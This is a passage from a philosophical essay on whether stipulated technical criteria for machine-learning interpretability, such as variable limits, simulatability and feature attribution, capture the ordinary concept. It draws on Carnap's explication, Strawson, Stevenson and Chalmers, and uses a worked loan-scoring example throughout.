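The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a more general way to find such cases. In the 1970s, some AI programs represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You* explains that these nodes contained only a suggestive English name. McDermott advised programmers to replace such names with meaningless ones like G1073 and see whether they still admired the system.

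*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* applies the same test to interpretability. Its example is a small model in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks very easy to interpret. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves every calculation the same but makes the model look obscure. The same mathematics could also describe how a person's sleep depends on room temperature and exercise.

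With its variables renamed, the loan formula becomes

score = 2v<sub>1</sub> − 3v<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub>

The renamed model still has three variables and is still additive, monotone and linear. It is as short as before and belongs to the same complexity class. It also remains simulatable, because a person can work through it in the same five steps. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant whose values are 3, 2 and 2. The applicant can check that the score is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 and that it would have been 5 if v<sub>2</sub> had been 1. Under the original names, the applicant could have replied that they had missed only one payment, but nobody can dispute a v<sub>2</sub> of 2 without knowing what v<sub>2</sub> is.

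Lipton's decomposability rules out the renamed formula because it requires an intuitive explanation for each input. The definitions that require the model and its user to share concepts also rule it out. But these conditions concern more than the form of the model, because whether "v<sub>2</sub>" or "missed payments" means anything to an applicant depends on the applicant.

A defender of criteria of form could answer that renaming the variables takes away something other than interpretability. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something in the world, and deals only with the first, specifically with understanding what function the model computes. On this account, people grasp a function by seeing its form, varying an input and watching the output, or anticipating roughly what will happen. Someone can do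 all this with v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub>, so by this standard the renamed formula should be about as interpretable as the original. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable* takes the opposite view, that connecting a model's internal symbols to things outside it is "exactly what interpretability is all about".

Both are reasonable things to want. An engineer who needs to know how the function behaves may be content with the renamed formula, but the applicant isn't, and people asked for interpretable models partly on behalf of applicants. Räz also argues that people need to know what a model does before they can challenge its decisions, but the applicant with a v<sub>2</sub> of 2 needs to know more than what the model does.

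One reader of the sprinkler essay pointed out a limit to the renaming test. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, it is sensible to call the second less interpretable. The same is true of the lender's models. A few applicants who compared their scores might work out what v<sub>2</sub> stands for, but they would have little hope with 300 unnamed variables. So a short formula helps, but it isn't enough.

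Labels are not enough either, because they can be wrong. Someone who sees a node labelled "sprinkler" may think they know what it represents without checking, but a node labelled "tree" needs as much checking as an unlabelled neuron in a network. If the lender counts payments that arrive a day late as missed, the label "missed payments" misleads applicants about the formula, and they can't detect the error by reading the formula.

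### Causes and justifications

Suppose the lender restores the names, and they are accurate. The refused applicant now knows that two missed payments took six points off the score. That is the cause of the refusal, but Krishnan distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. In a passage that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan writes that the causal process in a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". Similarly, a person who is asked why they gave an answer might describe their neurons' firing completely and correctly, and the listener would still not know whether the person had a good reason.

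The two are easier to confuse in the loan formula, because a cause such as "You missed two payments" also sounds like a justification for refusing a loan. But if training had put the weight of −3 on the number of siblings an applicant has, "You have two siblings" would be the cause of the refusal in the same sense, and the formula would be just as short and easy to follow. The formula doesn't contain what the lender would need to justify the weight on missed payments, which is evidence that people who miss payments repay less often and an argument that it is fair to judge this applicant by that evidence.

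*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* makes this argument about medicine. Its examples of interpretable AI are linear equations, logistic equations and fairly simple decision trees, and users can scrutinise every part of them. It argues that this scrutiny gives users no justification for accepting a particular decision. Even knowing how the algorithm reached the decision does not help to justify it "except by sheer coincidence".

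That last claim seems too strong. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model shows how the model reaches its outputs, and it is also an excellent reason not to accept them. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, take a more moderate position. They think a right to explanation is mainly a right to the reasons that justify a decision. Giving those reasons requires some explanation of the decision, but not a full account of how the model works.

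An account of the cause therefore helps people look for a justification, or discover that there isn't one. But an applicant who wanted a justification could still lack one, even if the criterion guaranteed complete understanding of the model's workings.

### A dilemma for definitions

A researcher who adopts a criterion as a definition of interpretability either intends it to capture the ordinary concept or doesn't. If the researcher does, someone has to check the criterion against an account of that concept, and Krishnan argues that no adequate account exists. If not, the criterion may be clear and useful, but it doesn't answer a question people asked using the word in its ordinary sense. Only the first half of this dilemma comes from Krishnan's abstract; the second was added in the reconstruction.

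Logicians already use "interpretable" without trying to capture the ordinary concept. Under a 1953 definition that Barbiero and colleagues cite as an inspiration, a theory T is interpretable in a theory S if some translation turns every theorem of T into a theorem of S. No one complains that the definition leaves out human understanding, because no one thinks it is about whether people understand T.

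In machine learning, people who propose definitions usually want to capture the ordinary concept. Barbiero and colleagues say that their 2025 definition covers and formalises the informal ones that researchers already use. One of these, from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently" predict its results. The 2025 definition requires the model and the user to reach the same results, which covers "correctly", but nothing in its equation corresponds to "efficiently". Someone who spends fifty minutes per applicant working through the long formula satisfies the equation but would hardly count as predicting the results efficiently. Comparisons like this can show that two definitions differ, but not that either one is right about the concept.

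The same problem comes up when philosophers propose the definition. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) separate interpretability from explainability. As Beisbart and Räz report their view, a neural network's outputs are already explainable, for instance as effects in a network of causes, but the explanation may be too complex to understand. Interpretation then means making that explanation easier to understand by relating it to a second one. Beisbart and Räz find the distinction "rather stipulative". They object that computer scientists who work on interpretability don't usually have an explanation they want to interpret. These scientists want to understand a model and its behaviour.

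Someone could try to avoid the dilemma with an explication in Carnap's sense, which keeps the central uses of a concept and decides the rest. But critics who reject every formal definition also have a problem. In January 2026 Barbiero and colleagues called interpretability research "fundamentally ill-posed" because existing definitions do not describe how to test a model for interpretability or design an interpretable one. They have a point, since an engineer who has only the word "understandable" doesn't know what to build. Still, the applicant learns something from a testable criterion only if it is connected with what the applicant wanted to know.

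### The approval that comes with the word

A researcher who isn't trying to capture the ordinary concept could give the criterion a new name. Keeping the old name has an effect that the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described in "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938). A persuasive definition gives "a new conceptual meaning to a familiar word" while the word's emotive meaning stays much the same (Stevenson, quoted in Aberdein, *Persuasive Definition*, 1998). People's existing feelings about the word then attach to something else.

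ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One lists the faults in the friend's education and conversation and concludes that the friend lacks culture. The other answers that culture in its true sense is imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has. "Culture" is still a compliment under this definition, but now the second speaker can apply it to the friend. Stevenson thought that persuasive definitions usually work by making a vague term more precise, and that people use them "consciously or unconsciously".

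A limit of seven variables fits this description closely, even if the people who propose it are honest. People approve of interpretable models because they expect to be able to understand them. A lender that defines interpretability by this limit can truthfully advertise the formula with v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> as interpretable, and customers will think better of the formula even though they can't understand it.

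"Interpretable" is a less emotive word than "culture", and Stevenson was mainly concerned with moral argument, but the word can still have practical consequences. Barbiero and colleagues offer their four symmetries partly as a framework for verifying that models comply with safety standards and regulations. If a regulation requires interpretable models so that people can understand the decisions models make about them, a model that passes the test serves that purpose only to the extent that the symmetries produce that understanding.

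McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody of what it does.

The advice also works for the word "interpretable". If we call the limit of seven variables K7, "The lender's model is K7" is as true and as easy to check as before, but a customer who hears it will ask why K7 matters. The lender then has to give a reason, perhaps that most people can follow a sum with only a few terms. The lender could leave that reason out when the model was called "interpretable". *EIS II*, an essay on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, holds that the term is of no fundamental importance to an engineer. Anyone who agrees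 should be able to switch to K7 without losing anything.

### Criteria that reliably produce understanding

The obvious defence of K7 is that people generally understand models that meet it. This may well be true, but it is a claim about people that evidence could refute.

Suppose a publisher stipulates that "legible" means "in 12-point type or larger". Most readers can probably read 12-point type, but the publisher knows this from experience with readers and could not have learned it from the definition. A page of 12-point type printed in pale yellow on white would be legible by stipulation, even though nobody could read it. Chemists can likewise tell from the structure of a substance such as sugar whether it will dissolve in water, because they or their predecessors tested many substances.

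For the lender, the claim might be that applicants who see a formula with at most seven variables are better at predicting decisions, or at spotting wrong entries, than applicants who see a longer one. Rudin's case for sparsity appeals to a similar claim about how many items people can handle at once. The lender's claim could hold for predicting decisions but not for spotting errors, or for bank staff but not for customers. If "interpretable" means "having at most seven variables", none of these results could count for or against the statement that short formulas are interpretable.

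Doshi-Velez and Kim propose deriving operational definitions of interpretability from data, so the evidence about people comes before the definition. They also observe that rigorous research on fairness and privacy blossomed once researchers had formalised their criteria. The argument in steps is no reason to avoid such formal criteria. A criterion with good evidence behind it is a good proxy, and the applicant can rely on it because of that evidence, which would be just as good if everyone called the criterion K7.

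### Users modelled as functions

According to step 2, a technical criterion can hold regardless of what anyone knows. This seems false for definitions that mention a user, such as the 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues. In that definition, the user is a function, h, that assigns an answer to every input.

The definition doesn't require h to be a person. If two computers both run the long formula, they agree about every applicant, so each is completely interpretable to the other. Barbiero and colleagues compare their procedure to the Turing test, in which the judge also sees only a system's answers. They add that "not all interpretable functions can be easily understood by all users", and explain that interpretability is relative to a user. But the equation has no term for "easily", just as it had none for "efficiently".

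They also describe a case in which the translation gets meanings wrong but the answers still match. A model's concepts have Latin names, and the translation into English swaps "zero" and "one". Both routes can still lead to the same answer about whether a number is even.

Something similar could happen at the bank if its model approves applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record, and the translation swaps the two labels. The model and the user would agree in all four possible cases, because "both" doesn't depend on the order. But an applicant with a steady job and a missed payment would hear that the problem is the job, and a letter from an employer would make no difference. Barbiero and colleagues know about this problem and call for an extra step that selects the right translation. Their January 2026 definition requires the translation to preserve meaning.

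Representing a person by a function is legitimate in principle. Teachers can judge whether a pupil understands long division from the pupil's answers alone. If h gave the same answers as a particular applicant, including the answers to "What would change the decision?" and "Which entry is wrong?", agreement between h and the model would be good evidence that the applicant understands the model.

But then h has to describe the applicant accurately, and the only way to check that is to observe applicants. If h describes an ideal applicant who knows every term and never makes a mistake, the definition establishes what such a person could follow, but not whether a real applicant could. The group partly accepts this in its theory of June 2026, which leaves the choice of premises about the user to user studies. A definition that mentions a user therefore escapes step 2 only to the extent that someone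 has checked the imagined user against real ones.

### Judging a definition without an account of the concept

Defenders of stipulation can also use Krishnan's argument against the critics. If there is no adequate account of interpretability, nobody can show whether a criterion fits the concept, so the critics cannot show that a stipulated criterion fails to fit it.

This is not a good answer, because people can judge particular cases without a general account. A child who has never defined "sibling" can still point out that a sister is one. Similarly, on any plausible account of understanding, an applicant who doesn't know what v<sub>2</sub> stands for doesn't understand why the lender refused the loan. Räz compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where different propositions need different methods but it is fairly easy to check whether a given proof is acceptable.

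Räz uses clear cases to reject several formal definitions. Linear models and small decision trees are standard examples of interpretable models. Small trees are generally not linear, continuous or monotone, so none of these properties can be necessary for interpretability. Räz also considers limiting how many variables may interact, since people can draw the joint effect of two variables but cannot easily draw the joint effect of more. But all three variables interact in the lender's tree, and an applicant can still follow it by answering at most three questions.

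Only constant functions are both linear models and trees. Räz calls these functions maximally interpretable. A lender that refused every applicant would have such a model. But if interpretability were defined as being constant, neither the loan formula nor the lender's tree would be interpretable.

Räz concludes, against Krishnan, that interpretability can be a goal in its own right even though it takes different forms in different models. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher reply that Krishnan's argument gives no reason to stop trying to define interpretability. Krishnan's own conclusion is fairly cautious. In a sentence that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan writes that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

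Some cases are unclear, however. Some people would say that an applicant who can do the small network's arithmetic understands it, others would object that j − 2m has no plain meaning, and no account of the concept settles who is right. A stipulation that decides such a case does not get the ordinary concept wrong, just as a statistician does not get "unemployed" wrong by counting the student one way or the other. Critics can still point out that the applicant does not learn whether the lender has made a mistake, or how to find it, from being told that the network is interpretable.

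## When a technical definition can replace an ordinary concept

Scientists often redefine everyday words, and the new definitions are usually an improvement. When astronomers found Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, they could not say whether it was a tenth planet, because "planet" had no accepted definition. In 2006 they adopted one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, uses the case to introduce explication. Few people would object that the astronomers saved only the word, and a researcher who defines "interpretable" as "having at most seven variables" could argue that the objection doesn't apply to that definition either.

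### Carnap's four requirements

Rudolf Carnap's example in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) was "fish". The everyday word once covered roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it for their own purposes with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis: cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Carnap set four requirements for a replacement of this kind:

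- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Piscis still covers herring and trout.
- Exactness: explicit rules say when the new concept applies.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept supports many general statements. For an empirical concept these are laws, and for a logical concept they are theorems.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are as simple as the other requirements allow.

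Carnap's four criteria for a replacement concept are similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. All four are matters of degree, and simplicity matters mostly when the other three don't settle the choice. Carnap allowed "considerable differences" in meaning if they made the new concept more fruitful. His example was Piscis, the concept zoologists adopted in place of the ordinary concept of fish as animals that live in water. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011) quotes his explanation that the members of Piscis share far more properties with one another than water animals in general do. Someone who knows only that an animal lives in water can infer little about its blood or how it breathes, since whales, crabs and cod all live there.

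A definition of "fish" that included whales would have been closer to the everyday word but less useful to zoologists. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict in general, and that fruitfulness mattered more to Carnap.

Justus infers that explication breaks the rule that a definition should not let anyone prove essentially new claims. The fish example doesn't seem to support this. Zoologists could have stated every law about Piscis by writing out "cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life" each time. The definition marked out a group worth studying, but zoologists still had to study the group to find the laws. If a limit of seven variables turned out to be as fruitful, that would likewise be because of what researchers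 discovered about models within the limit.

### Strawson's charge and Carnap's answer

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication cannot solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts and serves only "to change the subject". He wrote that offering a scientific definition to someone puzzled by such a concept is like offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

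Pinder reconstructs the argument behind these remarks with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. So it seems the plate is neither, which is hard to believe. If everyone talks about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because the plate has one temperature and a person's sensations can be a poor guide to it. But changing the concept doesn't identify the faulty step in the original argument or explain why it seemed sound. Pinder adds that this objection applies only if the new concept completely replaces the old one. People who keep both can still return to the question about warmth.

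Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody complains that this evades the problem of using the pocketknife correctly. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this answer inadequate because the bacteriologist never had a problem about the pocketknife, whereas the people Strawson had in mind do have a problem about the ordinary concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap also replied that many such problems arise only from the ambiguity of ordinary language, so it is no loss if they vanish.

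Maher's own, more modest defence is that an exact counterpart can help us find out whether an ordinary sentence is true. We construct the counterpart, prove or disprove it, and then translate the proof back into ordinary language to see whether it still convinces. In trying to write the counterpart, we often find that the original sentence was incomplete. For example, nobody can make "Customers can understand the long formula" exact without saying which customers, what they are to understand and how long they have.

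The refused loan applicant is more like the bacteriologist than Strawson's philosopher. The applicant wants to know whether the lender counted a payment wrongly, and isn't puzzled about the concept of interpretability. If a technical criterion helped with that, the applicant would have little reason to care that it departed from ordinary usage. More generally, Pinder holds that explication is unproblematic when nobody is trying to clarify the concept being replaced. So Strawson's charge alone does not defeat the technical criteria. But Carnap's analogy supports them only if they serve the applicant's purpose, as the microtome serves the bacteriologist's.

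### Computability

The best example for defenders of stipulation comes from mathematics. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any formula of logic, whether it is provable. To prove that no such procedure exists, they had to define "mechanical procedure".

The informal idea was already fairly clear. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) lists its four conditions: a method has finitely many exact instructions, gives its result after finitely many steps, requires no ingenuity, and could in principle be carried out by a human with pencil and paper. Long multiplication is an example.

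Kurt Gödel defined the computable functions as those whose values follow from a system of equations by fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the λ-calculus, a notation in which calculating means substituting one expression into another. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. All three definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Turing sketched part of the proof in an appendix dated 28 August 1936. He described Church's notion as equivalent to his own but "very differently defined", in a passage quoted in *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020). The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these are also the functions a person could calculate by rule.

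Equivalent definitions could still share a mistake, so Turing also analysed what a human clerk does when calculating. The clerk takes in a limited number of symbols at a glance, has a limited number of states of mind, and changes the page a little at a time. A machine can copy each of these steps. This analysis persuaded Gödel, who had doubted Church's proposal. He later credited the work on computability with giving the first "absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that does not depend on the formal language chosen.

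Critics of stipulation cannot reject it just because interpretability is an epistemological concept. Computability is also about what a person could do, and a technical definition captured it.

However, Turing's clerk has unlimited time and paper, and with the same resources anyone could work through any neural network. At five seconds a step, the clerk would finish a billion-step calculation of one output in about 160 years. To exclude such cases, a definition has to include the limits of actual people, which makes it much harder for the definition to replace the ordinary concept successfully. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) calls the Church-Turing thesis a "rare and unusually successful case of explication" and contrasts it with feasible computation, meaning what a computer can do with realistic resources. A formal definition of feasible computation tends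 to make one use of a vague idea more precise while serving other uses less well.

The usual definition of feasibility is PTIME, which allows the number of steps to grow as any fixed power of the problem's size n. A method that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps therefore qualifies, even though it needs about 10<sup>30</sup> steps when n is only 2. Simulatability, Lipton's requirement that a person can work through the model in reasonable time, is feasibility for a person working by hand. It is also hard to say where the limit should be for simulatability, and people differ more in speed and patience than computers do in what they can compute.

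### Intelligence as what the tests measure

In "Intelligence as the Tests Test It" (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. The physicist Percy Bridgman turned this kind of definition into a general doctrine, operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. He accepted that, strictly speaking, surveyors who measure length with a rod and astronomers who measure it with light have two concepts of length.

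Such definitions are easy to apply. Two psychologists who give a child the same test and mark it correctly cannot disagree about the result. But if the child had memorised the answer sheet, most people would say that the test failed to measure the child's intelligence. A strict reading of Boring's definition implies instead that memorising the answers made the child more intelligent. It also rules out asking whether the test underrates children who speak another language at home. If a second test ranked the same children differently, this would not count against either test, because each would define its own kind of intelligence.

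Boring's own view was less rigid than the slogan. He admitted that the definition was narrow, thought a more technical term would have been better, and expected further research to extend the definition. Psychologists had known since Charles Spearman's 1904 work that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that the tests have something in common. They learned this by comparing tests. The comparison could not have supported any of the tests if the subject of each had simply been defined as whatever that test measured.

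Turing could have stipulated that "computable" means "computable by my machine" without arguing for it. The definition would have been the same, but nobody would have had a reason to believe that a clerk could not do more than the machine. The proof that no machine can decide every formula would then not have shown that clerks have the same limit. Similarly, if we only stipulate that a model is interpretable when it has at most seven variables, we have no reason to believe that loan applicants can understand such a model.

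### Banning the word

Some disagreements about definitions are empty, and David Chalmers offers a way to identify them in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He starts from William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep it between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being first in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel are, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

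In Chalmers's method, the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose truth would help to settle the original dispute. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was almost certainly verbal. When the question has the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, one for each side's definition. He also applies the idea to whales. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish but accepts that it has lungs and warm blood, so he and the zoologists need not disagree about any fact about whales.

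Suppose two researchers argue over whether the long formula, the sum of 300 weighted variables, is interpretable. One means that each variable makes a separate contribution (interpretable<sub>1</sub>). The other means that a person can work through the model in ten minutes (interpretable<sub>2</sub>). They agree that the contributions are separate and that the arithmetic takes fifty minutes. If they care only about these two facts, they have no disagreement left.

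A lender and a consumer group might also disagree about whether the three-variable loan formula is interpretable. If they avoid the word "interpretable", the lender may say only that the formula has three variables, and the group will agree. Or the lender may say that refused customers who see the formula can spot a wrong entry. If the group denies this, they have a real disagreement, which they could settle by showing the formula to customers. They might agree on that point and still disagree about whether the lender owes customers a justification for subtracting three points per missed payment. That dispute is about fairness, so counting variables or testing customers wouldn't settle it.

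Banning the word "interpretable" also deals with the dilemma for definitions, because researchers then have to say whether a claim is about the model's form or about what people can do with the model.

Chalmers notes an exception. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, even if those disagreements were real. Perhaps "understand" is similarly basic. Two people could agree about everything an applicant can predict, correct and challenge, and still disagree about whether the applicant really understands the decision. Chalmers thinks such basic concepts are rare. Even if understanding is one of them, the applicant can ask most of the important questions in other words.

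In some settings, people cannot just drop a word. Chalmers mentions laws, contracts and words with strong connotations, such as "torture". A lender whose contract promises an "interpretable" model has to settle what the word covers, even if the dispute is verbal. Elsewhere, he advises people to stop asking what X really is, list the roles that X should play, and see what can play them.

### Whether a revised concept keeps its topic

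Strawson's charge is one of the main problems for philosophers who study conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. Herman Cappelen replies in *Fixing Language* (2018) that topics are coarser than meanings, so a word can come to apply to different things while people go on talking about the same topic. When a country first lets two women marry, "marriage" there covers couples it did not cover before. But someone who asks how marriage affects taxes the year before the change, and again the year after, has hardly changed the subject.

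Sarah Sawyer objects in "The Role of Concepts in *Fixing Language*" (2020) that Cappelen's theory makes no use of concepts and so cannot explain what keeps the topic the same. In Sawyer's view, a concept can stay fixed while the word's meaning changes, and this keeps the topic the same. Sawyer has a point, because "same topic" is a weak test unless something determines when the topic has changed. But if interpretability is defined by number of variables, telling whether the concept has stayed the same is no easier than telling whether the topic has.

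Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, has a more practical standard, which is that the new concept must be able to replace the old one in the relevant contexts. Brun remarks that the everyday concept of fish is perfectly appropriate for fishmongers, although biologists had to replace it. By this standard, a limit on the number of variables might replace "interpretable" for an engineer who wants models that are quick to check, but not for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

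Continuity of topic would not be enough for the applicant anyway. If the applicant asks "Why can't I see what went wrong?", the reply "It has only three variables" is on topic but doesn't answer the question.

### Convergence and derivation

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, ask how anyone could show that a formal measure captures an intuitive idea. They compare methods for explaining models with statistics such as the average. An explanation summarises a function that is too complicated to take in, much as an average summarises a large data set. Either is useful only if people know which of their questions it answers.

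Nobody can strictly prove that a formal measure matches an informal idea. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to a proof. In a convergence argument, different attempts to formalise the idea turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability. An argument by derivation starts from properties that any formalisation of the idea should have and proves that only one candidate has them all. Their example is Cox's theorem, which philosophers use to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

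They then consider feature attribution, a family of methods that divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. These methods are supposed to show which inputs were important, but they give very different answers. Bordt and colleagues call this "divergence" and conclude that the methods cannot all formalise the same concept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

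Much of this disagreement comes from hidden choices, such as the choice of baseline, the case with which a method compares the input. The loan formula, 2j − 3m + s, gives 5 points to an applicant with three years in the job, one missed payment and two months' savings. If the baseline is someone who has zero for everything, the job contributes +6, the missed payment −3 and the savings +2. If the baseline is an average customer, who has five years in the job, one missed payment and one month's savings and scores 8, the job contributes −4, the missed payment 0 and the savings +1. Both calculations are correct, but the job is the applicant's greatest strength in the first and the only weakness in the second.

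*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes a more rigorous measure. The measure finds every minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, and scores each fact by the share of those sets that include it. In the yes-or-no version of the loan formula, a steady job gives 2 points, a clean payment record 3 and savings 1, with approval at 4. An applicant who has all three has two minimal sets, one containing the job and the clean record, the other the clean record and the savings. The clean record therefore scores 1, and the job and the savings score ½ each, even though the job brings twice as many points as the savings. Existing methods often give different scores, which counts against them "if we agree" that the measure is correct, but mathematics cannot establish that it is.

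Deriving feature attribution methods from axioms has not justified their definition of attribution either. The proposed axioms include completeness (the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input) and linearity (the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions). *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar results. This is weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions, since we would expect methods built on the same assumptions to agree.

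The assumptions may also be wrong for the purpose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The lender's small network shows how an attribution can mislead:

3 × max(0, j − 2m) + 2 × max(0, s − j)

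The model gives the applicant described above a score of 3, one point short of approval. An otherwise identical applicant with no savings also gets 3. With that applicant as the baseline, standard complete methods assign the savings a contribution of zero, and a customer could easily conclude that saving more is pointless. But two more months' savings would raise the score to 5 and secure the loan. The customer could have discovered this by trying other amounts in the model. Bilodeau and colleagues observe that such repeated trials can beat more complex methods once the task is clearly defined.

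Bordt and colleagues think some explanations succeed. A counterfactual explanation answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", and the answer clearly holds only for the case at hand. They doubt that any single statistic will capture ideas as broad as "trust" or "understanding". They recommend asking which specific questions a model can answer instead of whether it is interpretable, which is close to Chalmers's advice.

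### Testing the criteria for interpretability

The proposed criteria for interpretability fail the convergence test. Additivity and simulatability are not equivalent, since the long formula meets only the first and the small network only the second. Barceló and colleagues' complexity measure even ranks linear models and decision diagrams differently depending on the question.

The definitions that compare a model with a user converge to some extent. Pan and Zhang require the outputs of the two to lie within a distance δ of each other. If this holds in every case and for every positive δ, the outputs must be identical. The 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues also requires identical outputs when the model and the user already describe cases in the same terms, so that the translation between them changes nothing. But both definitions start from agreement between outputs, whereas Turing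 and Church arrived at the same functions from different ideas. Neither definition gives an independent reason to think that agreement amounts to understanding.

Divergence would be less damaging if "interpretable" covered several concepts, each with its own good definition. Carnap eventually separated two senses of "confirm". In the first sense, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if it makes H likely, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold. In the second, E confirms H if it makes H more likely than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5% confirms the disease only in the second sense. Similarly, additivity and simulatability could define two kinds of interpretability. That is a reasonable defence, but then each kind needs its own evidence, and a result about one cannot support a claim about the other.

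It is undecided whether any criterion passes the derivation test. Barbiero and colleagues' June 2026 theory comes closest, since it derives three conditions from premises about an idealised user. The conditions are only as well supported as the premises, which leave important questions open. For instance, whether the long formula passes depends on whether the premises limit how many concepts a user can handle. The derivation will remain incomplete until there are agreed premises that single out one definition.

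Carnap's requirements give a more mixed result:

| Criterion | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most seven variables | Partly met: excludes the long formula but admits one with meaningless variable names | Met | Undecided | Met |
| Additivity | Fails: admits the long formula and excludes the lender's small tree | Met | Undecided | Met |
| Simulatability | Partly met: also admits meaningless names | Met once someone fixes the person and the time | Undecided | Met |
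| Computational complexity | Partly met: ranks networks low but cannot separate the two formulas | Met | Met for theorems, undecided for laws about people | Partly met: needs a ranking for each question |
| Agreement within δ | Fails: an officer who knows the formula but thinks it too harsh gets a low score | Met once someone fixes δ and the user | Undecided | Met |
| Inference equivariance (2025) | Partly met: ignores the user's effort | Met once someone fixes the user and the translation | Undecided | Met |
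| Three symmetries (June 2026) | Undecided: depends on how well the idealised user matches real ones | Met once someone fixes the premises | Undecided | Partly met: needs a detailed description of the user |

Exactness is the easiest requirement to meet, especially since Carnap later asked only that the new concept be more precise than the old one. Even simulatability, whose definition includes the vague phrase "reasonable time", is more precise than "understandable".

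Similarity is harder to judge. Carnap did not require a replacement to fit every case, so a mismatch such as the formula with meaningless names does not by itself rule out a definition. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gained a category whose members share many properties. A researcher who counts the formula with meaningless names as interpretable should offer applicants a comparable gain.

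That gain would have to show up as fruitfulness, and what counts as fruitful depends on the kind of concept. People who ask whether a model is interpretable want to know what someone can learn from it, so a fruitful definition of interpretability has to support general laws about people. For example, the lender might claim that short formulas help applicants spot wrong entries. Only tests with people can establish such laws. If interpretability were a logical concept, theorems would be enough, and the complexity measure would already look fruitful.

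## Stipulating for a limited purpose in engineering and regulation

Defenders of technical criteria can accept that only tests with people establish laws about understanding, and still argue that engineers and inspectors need criteria they can use now. British law on drink-driving shows how a stipulated limit can help. Until 1967, prosecutors had to prove that drink had impaired the driver, which was difficult. Parliament then made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The limit did not define "unfit to drive", since some people drive badly at 60, but the police could measure the alcohol and drivers could know the rule in advance.

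The modest defence of a seven-variable limit is similar. The limit need not capture the ordinary concept of interpretability if developers can build to it and inspectors can check whether they have. A lender that clearly defines "interpretable" in a contract as "having at most seven variables" misleads nobody who reads the contract. However, Parliament also had reason to believe that people drive worse as they drink more, and the modest defence needs comparable evidence for the seven-variable limit.

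### Definitions that engineers can test

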